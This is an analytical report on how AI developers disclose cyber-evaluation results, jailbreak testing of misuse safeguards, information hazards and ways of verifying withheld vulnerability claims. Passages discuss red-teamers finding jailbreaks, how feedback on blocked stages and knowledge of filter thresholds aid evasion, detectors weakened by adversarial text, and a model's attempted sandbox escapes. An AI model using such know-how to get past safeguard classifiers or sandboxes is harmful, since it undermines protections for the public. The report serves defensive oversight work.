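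Four private organizations also tested the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. The jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block while leaving the model able to do the work. The second condition matters because a jailbreak can also make the model worse at writing exploits. OpenAI gave the testers more information than an ordinary user gets, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

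The outside result doesn't contradict the internal one. OpenAI's own testers had access to Astra's reasoning, and the card does not state whether the jailbreaks they found would have met the criteria for the outside tests. But without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how reassuring it is that none produced a qualifying jailbreak. If testers made n independent attempts and none succeeded, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 3/n, or 3% for 100 attempts and 0.03% for 10,000. These limits would be only a rough guide, because testers learn from failed attempts and an attacker might use a method that none of them tried.

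OpenAI's report on an outside test of its biology safeguards is easier to interpret. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. For Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra's protection was therefore better, but it also refused more harmless requests. OpenAI names the tester here, but it doesn't name the four private organizations in its account of their tests.

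### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind report safeguards

Anthropic is relatively precise about which kinds of work it blocks. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the safeguards match those of Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to the September card for Fable 5.1, that stronger model may now do so too, while other risky exchanges remain blocked. The security company NeuralTrust adds that Opus 5 may not search for flaws in compiled programs, because defenders usually have their own source code and an attacker often has only the finished program.

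A security team can use this rule to tell whether the public model will do a particular job. The rule also shows that a developer can loosen restrictions while its models become more capable. Neither the rule nor the change shows how often the safeguards enforce the rule correctly.

NeuralTrust describes a design for Opus 5 similar to OpenAI's, in which a first check monitors the model's internal activity and a second model examines flagged conversations. Anthropic also has a verification programme for defenders. When Fable 5 launched, however, blocked requests could be answered by the older Opus 4.8 instead of refused. CyberScoop points out that if Opus 4.8 gave all of Fable 5's cyber answers, users would still get impressive help, though no more than they could already get elsewhere. A reader would therefore need Opus 4.8's capability scores to judge the remaining risk. Anthropic admitted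 that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they sometimes blocked harmless requests.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page describes its model cards as summaries and directs readers to separate safety reports for full evaluation results and mitigation plans. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as providing "essential information", including mitigation approaches. ConductAtlas summarizes the card for a later model in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. According to that summary, the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, and its mitigations remained active, which tells readers that safeguards exist but not how well they work.

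The separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that Google DeepMind's work on cyber risk focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. The same approach would suit safeguards, since a safeguard that can't stop every attacker may still make an attack too expensive for most. The Astra card's figures can't be used this way because they cover what OpenAI spent on testing, not what a successful jailbreak would cost.

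Alongside its full cards, Anthropic also publishes a page that briefly summarizes each model's capabilities, safety evaluations and deployment safeguards. It listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 there on October 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Of the three developers, OpenAI shows most clearly how access changes what a model will do, because it reports results on the same tasks with and without Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's rule about source code and compiled programs is easier for customers to apply.

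### Fuller reports or tested summaries

Some safeguard details are better kept private. OpenAI calls the safeguards part of the Astra card a public summary of a longer internal report. A summary may be enough if competent outsiders have tested the system, since they can examine material the public can't see. Most readers couldn't evaluate the full technical report anyway. They want to know whether someone independent tried hard to break the safeguards and what happened.

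The case for fuller reporting is that developers take more care when they know they will have to publish failures. A summary can also miss failures in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biology did not run on these chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A description of how the classifiers worked could have been accurate the whole time. Testers who attacked the public product would probably have missed the problem too, because it affected contractors' traffic.

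Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report. This shows that a detailed report can reveal a failure that outsiders would have struggled to find, but it's weaker evidence that publication improves safeguards. The filters were running again about four months before the report came out, so Anthropic may have fixed the problem for other reasons.

Another case shows that a safeguard assessment can quickly become outdated. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days because of a jailbreak and restored it on July 1. It then published a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks and offered researchers a programme for reporting them. Any testing Anthropic did before launch had not prevented the suspension. Later changes can also strengthen a system. Help Net Security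 reports that OpenAI added or strengthened several safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber, including protections against stolen credentials, but the results in the September card can't show the effect of those changes.

Outside testing is therefore a good substitute for publishing how a safeguard works, but not for publishing how well it worked. A statement that four organizations found nothing would be much more informative if it included the number of attempts, the version tested and the time the testers had. Naming the organizations would also help. A comment on thezvi's post about Gemini 3 criticizes Google for not naming its external testers, and argues that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their own reports took longer.

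## What could published details give an attacker?

An attacker can't learn how to break into a computer from the fact that Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym. But if OpenAI had published Astra's browser exploit before the browser's maker could fix the flaws, an attacker might have used it that day. Developers therefore have to decide how much detail to publish, as well as whether to publish cyber results at all.

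### Five levels of detail

The table separates five kinds of information a developer may have after testing a model. A transcript records the model's reasoning, its commands and the target's responses. If the attempt succeeded, the transcript usually contains a working exploit.

| Level of detail | What an attacker could gain | What a defender could gain | How long it stays sensitive | What OpenAI did for Astra |
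|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | A reason to try this model first | A reason to patch faster, and a figure to compare with later models | Briefly, if at all, because better models soon appear | Published it |
| Task description | An idea of which kinds of target the model can attack | An idea of which systems to protect first | Months for a general description; exact tasks, as long as the test is in use | Published broad types of target |
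| Transcript | Methods, and often a working exploit | Material for detecting similar attacks | Until most users install the fix; longer if the method works elsewhere | Withheld exploit mechanics |
| Unpatched vulnerability | A way into systems that their owners can't yet repair | For maintainers, the chance to fix it; for users, a reason to isolate the software | Until most users install the fix | Told the maintainers, withheld product names |
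| Safeguard's rules or thresholds | Help in finding requests that get through | For customers, knowledge of what the model refuses; for researchers, a way to find errors | As long as the developer uses the safeguard or a similar one | Published an outline, withheld the full report |

The most dangerous details, such as how to exploit an unpatched flaw, are useful to the fewest defenders. Only the software's maintainers can fix the flaw, and the AI developer can tell them privately. A warning that AI systems have become better at writing exploits is useful to anyone who runs software, and it needs to be published because the developer has no private way to reach every hospital and small business.

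The main risk of publishing the exact tasks is that later models may train on them, which would make the test unreliable. Attackers gain little from seeing tasks that use old, patched flaws.

Developers could also publish much more about how they obtained a score without describing an exploit. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published AI results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the token limit. A token limit gives an attacker almost nothing, but a custom scaffold is more sensitive because an attacker could copy it and get better results from the same model. OpenAI used the standard version of Codex for its expert-led searches, so naming the tool revealed little.

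### What OpenAI withheld about Astra

In its account of those searches, OpenAI names two types of target, a browser and an operating-system kernel, and says how long each attack took. To protect users who may not have the fixes yet, it doesn't name the products, give their exact configurations or explain how the exploits work. After the tests, it had Astra write vulnerability reports and patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and withholds the details until the maintainers have had time to fix it.

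OpenAI's reason for secrecy is therefore temporary. Once most users have installed the fixes, OpenAI could publish the exploits at much lower risk, but it doesn't say whether it will.

Naming the browser would reveal less than describing how its flaws work. Few browsers are widely used, so an attacker could guess which one it was, but would still have to find the flaws in a very large program. Browser makers regularly fix newly found flaws, so attackers already expect a popular browser to contain more. But for a product with few users and a maintainer who is slow to fix flaws, the name alone could direct attackers to an easy target.

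OpenAI was slightly more specific about Sandbox Bench. It withheld the names of the affected software during coordinated disclosure but published Astra's results by category: four of five runtimes, five of 14 file parsers and one of three egress proxies. OpenAI modelled these targets on its internal software, so the results hint at where its first layer of defence might be weak. It says its security doesn't depend on that layer, because the runtimes, for example, run inside containers and hardened virtual machines. OpenAI was more open about old flaws, and its discussion of contamination identifies two browser vulnerabilities by their public catalogue numbers, which date from 2023 and 2024.

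The safeguards section of the card summarizes an internal report containing details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, including information that might help attackers. The public summary outlines the misuse monitor's stages and gives examples of restricted work, such as developing exploit chains without trusted access. OpenAI also explains that accounts are reviewed when they cross risk thresholds, but doesn't publish the thresholds.

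OpenAI lists three cyber catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance. It withheld its three detailed biological scenarios as possible information hazards and showed them only to selected outsiders. Treating the two differently is reasonable because the cyber scenarios are less detailed. Self-spreading attacks have been familiar since the Morris worm of 1988, so a one-line description of one gives an attacker no new idea, but a detailed scenario with a particular pathogen might.

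### Information hazards and the balance between attack and defence

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. In Bostrom's terms, a data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that is already public, because an adversary has many options and doesn't know which is best.

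A working exploit is a data hazard, meaning that the data itself can be used to cause harm. An aggregate score contains no such data, but it could be a mild idea hazard, since Bostrom notes that showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. The first published evidence that a model could write browser exploits probably provided most of this encouragement. A rise from 78.5% to 100% on the same benchmark adds less, because rivals and attackers already know the task is possible.

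Bostrom catalogues harms without estimating how common or serious they are, or weighing them against the benefits of information, so calling a score an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare the harms and benefits. It was written after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI initially withheld in 2019. In that dispute, both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security.

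In this framework, a publication helps attackers more if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. The same conditions apply to defenders, but their benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

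Which attackers benefit depends on the level of detail published. Ready-made exploit code helps even people with very little skill. A transcript that shows a new technique could also help an expert group that had not thought of it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company frameworks concentrate on attackers with little skill and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. A developer that considered only novices might therefore underestimate how much a technical transcript could help experts. An aggregate score helps almost no attackers, because understanding it doesn't enable them to do anything new.

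Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing a software flaw often favours defence. Maintainers can usually create a patch within weeks, automatic updates distribute it, and it removes the flaw completely. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Building owners had no simple, fully effective remedy except to give up their master-key systems.

As in the lock case, no patch can remove what a benchmark score reveals, which is a model's general skill at writing exploits. Defenders can respond, for example by updating faster and monitoring more closely, but this takes time and money. The usual argument for disclosing software flaws therefore doesn't justify publishing a score. The better argument is that a score helps attackers very little, so even a modest warning to defenders can outweigh that help.

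Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases. That conclusion doesn't apply directly to cyber evaluation results, because it concerns research papers, code and trained models, which a reader can use to build something.

They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer published aggregate scores, attackers would learn how models rank and defenders would see a trend, whereas if every developer published exploits for unpatched flaws, attackers would have a steady supply of ways into real systems.

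### Research on disclosed software flaws

Attackers' responses to published flaws are easier to measure than their responses to scores. For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They did this in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the traffic against signatures of attacks on 328 vulnerabilities. Some of these vulnerabilities were still secret, some were public without a patch, and the rest had patches.

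On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Once the researchers accounted for the time since publication and patching, a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, though attacks gradually increased afterwards. A patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded, probably because attackers could learn from the patch where the flaw was before many users had installed it.

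The results on secret flaws come from few cases, since only 38 of the 328 flaws were secret in the first period and five in the last. Honeypots also can't show how attackers choose a particular organization, and their habits may have changed since 2003.

Arora and colleagues also model an attacker's decision. If the attacker chooses targets at random, an attack pays when

κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c] > C₀

Here κ is the number of attacks that the attacker can launch, ρ is the value of a success, n is the share of users whose systems have the flaw, and θ is the share of those users who have patched it. Each attack costs c, and the exploit has a one-off cost of C₀. Suppose the attacker can launch 10,000 attacks at 10 cents each, and each success is worth $5. If 20% of systems have the flaw and half of those are patched, the left side is $4,000, so the attacker profits if the exploit costs less than that.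 If the patched share rises to 90%, the left side falls to zero, and the attacker makes no profit even if the exploit is free.

Publishing an exploit reduces C₀ almost to zero for everyone. Publishing that a flaw exists lets more attackers know about it. A capable model can also reduce C₀, but only for people who can use it, and publishing its score doesn't make it easier to use. The score can increase attacks by leading more attackers to the model, or reduce them by persuading more users to patch. The honeypot data can't show which effect is larger.

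*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares full disclosure of security flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. It also raised the risk of a first attack after the report, but it doesn't seem to have increased the total volume of attacks. These findings support OpenAI's decision to withhold exploit mechanics.

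The spike after a patch also suggests that such details stay sensitive after the maintainers release a fix. The period after a fix may be more dangerous now than in 2003, since models can use a patch to help write an exploit, as they do in ExploitBench. A developer that published its transcript on the day of the patch would save attackers the work of developing an exploit from the patch.

### Does a high score attract attackers?

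Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard suggests an argument against publishing even the score. Attackers have limited time and many models to choose from, and a headline about a perfect score on an exploit benchmark might lead them to a model that can help them.

The usual reply is that attackers can try the models themselves. For a public model, this may take only a subscription and a few hours, and attackers learn more from a trial on their own target than from an average score across 41 browser flaws. Developers also advertise their models' programming skill, so removing the cyber score would not hide a strong model.

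This reply is weaker for safeguards-off results. Someone who tries Astra with an ordinary account finds that it completes very few exploit-writing tasks. The same person learns from the published score how much ability the restrictions hold back, and so how valuable a jailbreak or a stolen Daybreak account would be. They couldn't learn this by trying the model unless they had already got around the restrictions.

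Withholding the number would do little to solve the problem, though, because OpenAI also announced that Astra was Critical, which is all that someone looking for a powerful attack tool would need to know. OpenAI could have avoided the attention only by hiding the threshold decision too, and that would have left governments and software users without warning. Secrecy can also attract interest. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

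Neither side of this argument has much evidence. Bostrom, Shevlane and Dafoe, and Arora and colleagues all wrote before system cards reported exploit scores, and none of them document an attack that relied on a card. OpenAI cites no such attack when it explains what it withheld. Such an attack would be hard to recognize, because investigators might learn which model an attacker used without learning why the attacker chose it. So the lack of a documented attack is weak evidence that none has occurred.

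### Unreleased, restricted and open-weight models

Outsiders can't try an unreleased model, so the usual reply to the attention argument fails. But they can't use it for attacks either, unless they steal it. Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target, and a developer that announces a dangerous model takes on a similar risk. OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities by encrypting its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, and tightening access to them. Announcing a dangerous model also gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI's first warning about Astra included no score, but a score would probably have made little difference to a thief who already knew that the model might be Critical.

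An attacker who wants to use a restricted model may try to take over an approved user's account or deceive the developer into granting access. A high score gives attackers more reason to try either. Restricted access also makes publication more useful to defenders, because organizations outside the programme can't test the model themselves. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these organizations would not otherwise obtain the knowledge.

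Attackers can test open-weight models in private, so a published score only saves them some time in choosing between models. This could help the criminals whom the NCSC has seen using inexpensive open-weight models, but much less than having the model itself does. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that releasing a model's weights especially helps people who can't afford to train one. A developer that gets a worrying score before release can still publish the score and withhold the weights. After release, it can't recall the copies, and warning defenders is one of the few useful things it can still do.

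### Does a safeguard need secrecy?

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Its security should depend on a key, which the users can change if it leaks. A design is much harder to replace. If the design is published, experts can also find mistakes in it before an enemy does. Critics of "security through obscurity" make the same point about software.

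Some safeguards around a model can meet this standard. A developer can explain that it encrypts the weights and requires strong authentication without giving anyone the keys. If a key leaks, the developer can replace it.

A developer trains a learned filter on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and the filter then has to judge requests it has never seen. It has no secret key that separates the two groups perfectly. It makes errors that its designers can't fully list, and knowing the rules can help someone find them. OpenAI expects that any model based on deep learning will have some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. This is a weaker goal than Kerckhoffs's standard, which calls for security even against someone who knows the whole design.

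OpenAI's tests support keeping some details private. OpenAI says that access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies gave its own testers a significant advantage, and that feedback on blocked requests made the outside testers' search for weak points far more systematic. Neither group's results show how much longer the work would have taken without this extra information, so it is unclear how much keeping it private helps.

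An older case is Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to generate fake news and help detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that articles that had already passed Grover's detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the researchers retrained it on many such articles. They see this as a reason not to make a detection system freely available. Grover detected machine-written text, but a system that detects dangerous cyber requests also has to learn from examples how to tell two kinds of text apart.

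Secrecy can't be the main protection, because users learn something about the rules each time the model refuses. Honest customers also need to know the general rules, such as Anthropic's distinction between source code and compiled programs. The exact score at which a filter blocks a request is much less useful to them, and an attacker could use it to measure how close each attempt comes to getting past the filter.

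Published details can also remain useful to an attacker after the model they describe is retired. OpenAI trains some of Astra's classifiers separately for each model, but it also uses an updated version of a classifier from GPT-5.5 and earlier releases. Details of the older classifier might therefore still help someone attack Astra.

When researchers report a weakness in a model's filter, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can change the filter for every user at once, whereas most software makers have to wait for people to install an update. But the change may not completely remove the weakness, and a stricter filter may block more legitimate work. If the developer has also released the weights, people who downloaded them can run the model without the new filter.

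## How can a claim be checked when its details are withheld?

When a developer withholds an exploit to protect users, readers can't run it to see whether it works. They can look for confirmation from the software's maintainers, details published after a fix, a cryptographic commitment made in advance, or an assessment by an outsider who has seen the full evidence. Each supports a different part of a claim. For example, a maintainer can confirm that a flaw is real without knowing whether a model found it.

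### Confirmation by maintainers

Mozilla rated the 81 Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber high severity, and has released fixes for many of them. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* explains that Mozilla gives this rating to flaws that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. The 81 flaws are therefore real and serious, but the rating doesn't show whether the model wrote a working exploit for each one, how much human help or computing the search took, or how many other reports Mozilla rejected.

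In early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports from Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla issued 22 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and rated 14 of the flaws high-severity. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports were true positives. Both accounts can be right, because a real bug may not affect security. Someone who heard only that Mozilla had confirmed 112 bugs could overestimate the number of vulnerabilities fivefold.

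OpenAI's Linux results have much less outside support. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, 588 of the 948 kernel flaws for which the model helped develop exploits were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, so only their exploits need checking. The reported figures don't include any confirmations of the 588 from the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI also sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but that doesn't show that the maintainers agreed with them. The claim may still be true. A working exploit is better evidence of a serious flaw than a bug report, and the maintainers could test a few of the exploits.

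OpenAI's August claims about GPT-5.6 Cyber were also uneven in how easily readers could check them. The Hacker News (2026) identifies one flaw in the V8 browser engine by its catalogue number, CVE-2026-15903, and reports that Google patched it in July, so anyone can look it up. The largest claim was of over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel", which the company didn't name.

A maintainer's account is stronger evidence if the maintainer also ran the model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview on its own code, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes what its engineers saw in the logs, including many attempted sandbox escapes that an earlier design change had defeated. The engineers could see the model's failures as well as its successes, which they can't do with reports from OpenAI's researchers. CryptoSlate reports that Mozilla fixed 271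 bugs in Firefox 150 with the model's help and rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla is a customer of these tools and may be inclined to praise them, but other people can inspect its published fixes.

### Publication after a fix

Once maintainers have fixed a flaw, the developer can publish the details, and anyone with the skill can reproduce the attack on an old copy of the software. This is the strongest check on a single finding. Carlini and colleagues published the details of a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an unauthenticated attacker on the internet take full control of a server. They explain why the usual protections didn't apply and how Mythos Preview got around a 200-byte limit by splitting an attack of more than 1,000 bytes across six requests.

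The published cases are unrepresentative, though. In April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest. Readers could verify only a handful of the findings and had to trust Anthropic about the rest.

Anthropic now tracks its models' findings in open-source software on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the dashboard's figures for November 2 with those from its launch on May 22 (Anthropic, 2026).

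| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the later one covers other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, and because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November. The patched share of reported flaws still roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%. A patch is better evidence than an acknowledgement, which shows only that the maintainer responded.

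The 94.2% covers the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes those it considers most severe, so the figure can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates. It also includes flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix and duplicates of known bugs. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without a firm's review. In May, it said it did so because maintainers had asked for such reports. By November, it listed those requests as only one of its reasons.

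Publication can also show that a finding was less novel than it seemed. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The flaws were real, but someone else had probably found some of them first.

Mathematical results are easier to check because experts can follow the argument without waiting for a patch. After its work on faulty implementations of cryptography, Anthropic published an attack Claude had found on the algorithm behind HAWK, a digital signature scheme.

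### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer withhold a report and, when it later reveals the report, prove that it had it on a certain date. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

1. The developer writes a full report, m.
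2. It generates a long random secret, r.
3. It joins the two, computes the hash c = H(r ‖ m), and publishes c.
4. After the fix, it publishes r and m. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with c.

The secret prevents an attacker from guessing the report's contents. Suppose a report contained only the name of one of 100,000 functions and one of ten types of bug. Without a secret, an attacker could hash all one million combinations within seconds and see which one matched the published hash. If the hash also covered a 256-bit random secret, the attacker would have to guess that too, which isn't feasible.

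A match proves that the report existed when the developer published the hash and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the report is true or that a model wrote it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the committed files "could be empty".

Anthropic used commitments for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its post lists 15 hashes, seven for reports and eight for demonstrations of attacks. The targets include browsers, a virtual machine monitor, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and a phone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. As of July 17, it had replaced none of the 15 hashes. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was August 20, so the July count doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise.

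Anthropic's dashboard has a much larger ledger, with 7,349 hashes on November 2. The public identifiers listed there belong to 98 different findings, so Anthropic had opened at least 98 entries, or 1.3%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to download the document behind an opened entry and check its hash. These documents don't verify the April commitments, which used a shorter type of hash. Anthropic would have to publish the original files to open those.

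Each document in the ledger contains the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings available at the time. Sealing the ratings prevents Anthropic from later changing Claude's original judgement to match the maintainer's. Anthropic doesn't list a random secret among the contents, so secrecy depends on the document being too long and detailed to guess. That is probably true of a full technical description, but a random secret would be easy to add.

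A developer can mislead readers by publishing hashes of many doubtful reports and revealing only those that turn out to be right, such as three out of 100. Anthropic's rules guard against this by requiring it to keep every hash and mark withdrawn entries, so outsiders can count the reports it didn't reveal. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the report, readers see only the hash and the date, and can't learn what was wrong with the finding.

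The date also needs checking, because Anthropic takes "Date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. Proving the date requires a copy kept by someone else. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a May 23 post to a public security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) created this kind of record for one figure by quoting the count of 1,596 reported flaws.

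Outsiders can check whether a developer keeps to its disclosure schedule even when its ledger withholds the details of findings. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined the ledger almost three weeks after its launch. He counted 27 fixed findings, with none added since the first day, and ten findings whose details were still withheld after Anthropic's 90-day limit. The FreeBSD flaw, the best-known example from April, was missing. He also noted that Anthropic's policy calls for releasing details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but elsewhere describes a 45-day wait after a patch. By November, Anthropic had added the FreeBSD flaw and published the details of more than three times as many findings.

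### The dispute over Mythos Preview's findings

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but gave only about 50 organizations access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objected that the public had seen selected successes but not the rate of false alarms, and that similar models also report flaws in correct code.

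flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* was harsher. It complained that the 244-page system card contained no count of zero-days, no list of CVEs and no false-positive rate, and that the claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities appeared only in the announcement and a blog post. This is a fair criticism of the card, since a reader couldn't use it to test the most widely reported claim about the model.

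Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding details made some claims hard to verify. Their main evidence on quality was that contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases. They also argued that false alarms are rare for memory errors, because a standard tool detects whether the program has misused its memory. This argument doesn't cover logic bugs, such as a login check that someone can bypass, because no comparable tool exists for them.

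Some of the numbers also changed meaning as people repeated them. Schneier on Security described 181 usable attacks on Firefox. In the original experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts to exploit flaws that Mozilla had since patched, in a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox. The experiment therefore didn't produce 181 ways to break into an ordinary user's computer. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, so the experiment is still good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits.

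An independent research company tried to match one finding with an older model, Opus 4.6, and got it to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that Opus had needed human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview had found and exploited the flaw without any. Starting from a known flaw also avoids the expense of searching for one. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, a related operating system, took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, although the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50.

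The FreeBSD flaw was a poor test for distinguishing Mythos Preview from an older model because several standard protections did not apply to it. Anthropic could publish only its simplest exploits, which weaker models are most likely to reproduce. An older model's success therefore weakens the claim that this exploit required Mythos Preview, but is little evidence about the harder ones Anthropic withheld. A fairer comparison would give both models the same budget to search the same code with no flaws marked, and would include some patched code to count false alarms.

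In May, Anthropic released the counts that critics had asked for. Ottenheimer, who writes flyingpenguin, was not satisfied, noting that the model itself had estimated 6,202 findings to be high or critical, that people had checked 1,752 of them, and that maintainers had patched 75. He was right that the 90.6% accuracy rate applied only to the checked findings. But a low patch count is weak evidence that the rest were false, because volunteers maintain many of these projects and fixes take time.

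The November figures allow a better test because Anthropic compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. It reports 88% exact agreement overall, but agreement was lower in the top category. Claude rated 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%. They lowered most of the others to high. The firms also raised some findings to critical, which brought their total to 189, so Claude's count was about 60% too high.

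Together, the outside firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings from Anthropic's models as high or critical severity. The claim of "thousands" is plausible because nobody has reviewed many of the candidates, but it still rests partly on the model's own estimates. The critics were right that outsiders couldn't verify the claim in April, but the evidence since then has mostly supported Anthropic.

### What makes an outside reviewer informative?

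An outside reviewer who sees the full evidence can check things that a hash or a bug count doesn't reveal, such as how many attempts failed and whether the developer left out bad results. Readers then rely on the reviewer's judgement, so they need to know the conditions of the review, which reports rarely describe. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on several topics, from 0 for no coverage to 2 for full coverage. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero on selection and pay.

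With enough access, a reviewer can check a large claim from a small sample. Suppose a reviewer picked 50 of OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits at random and all 50 worked. The 95% confidence interval for the share of working exploits would start at about 93%, or roughly 880 exploits, and nobody would have to publish any of them. If OpenAI picked the 50, the result would show little about the rest. OpenAI could also publish hashes of all 948 beforehand, so that it couldn't repair or replace a weak exploit after learning which ones the reviewer had picked.

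How much time a reviewer had matters most when a test finds nothing, because a rushed reviewer may have missed an ability the model has, as Irregular may have done with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A reviewer also has to be free to publish unfavourable findings. Organizations in Project Glasswing at first had to keep their findings within the programme. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, under the usual rules of responsible disclosure. Before that change, outsiders could learn little from an organization's silence, because it might not have been allowed to voice doubts.

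The six firms that review Anthropic's findings work under contract to Anthropic. Payment doesn't make them dishonest, but any firm that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Their verdicts are still useful, partly because maintainers later examine the same reports and can expose a careless firm. Employees are less independent than these firms. When Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview, it gave the redacted text to an internal Stress-Testing Team, whose members may be rigorous but work for the company they are checking.

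A government institute such as AISI doesn't depend on a developer's fees, and it can design tests that the developer has never seen. AISI was also free to disclose the setup error in its Zero Energy range. But it needs developers to supply models before release, so they have some influence over what it can test and when. Public bodies can also leave out important context. Staufer and colleagues gave AISI's reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 above-average scores overall, but zero for describing how the evaluators were selected and paid.

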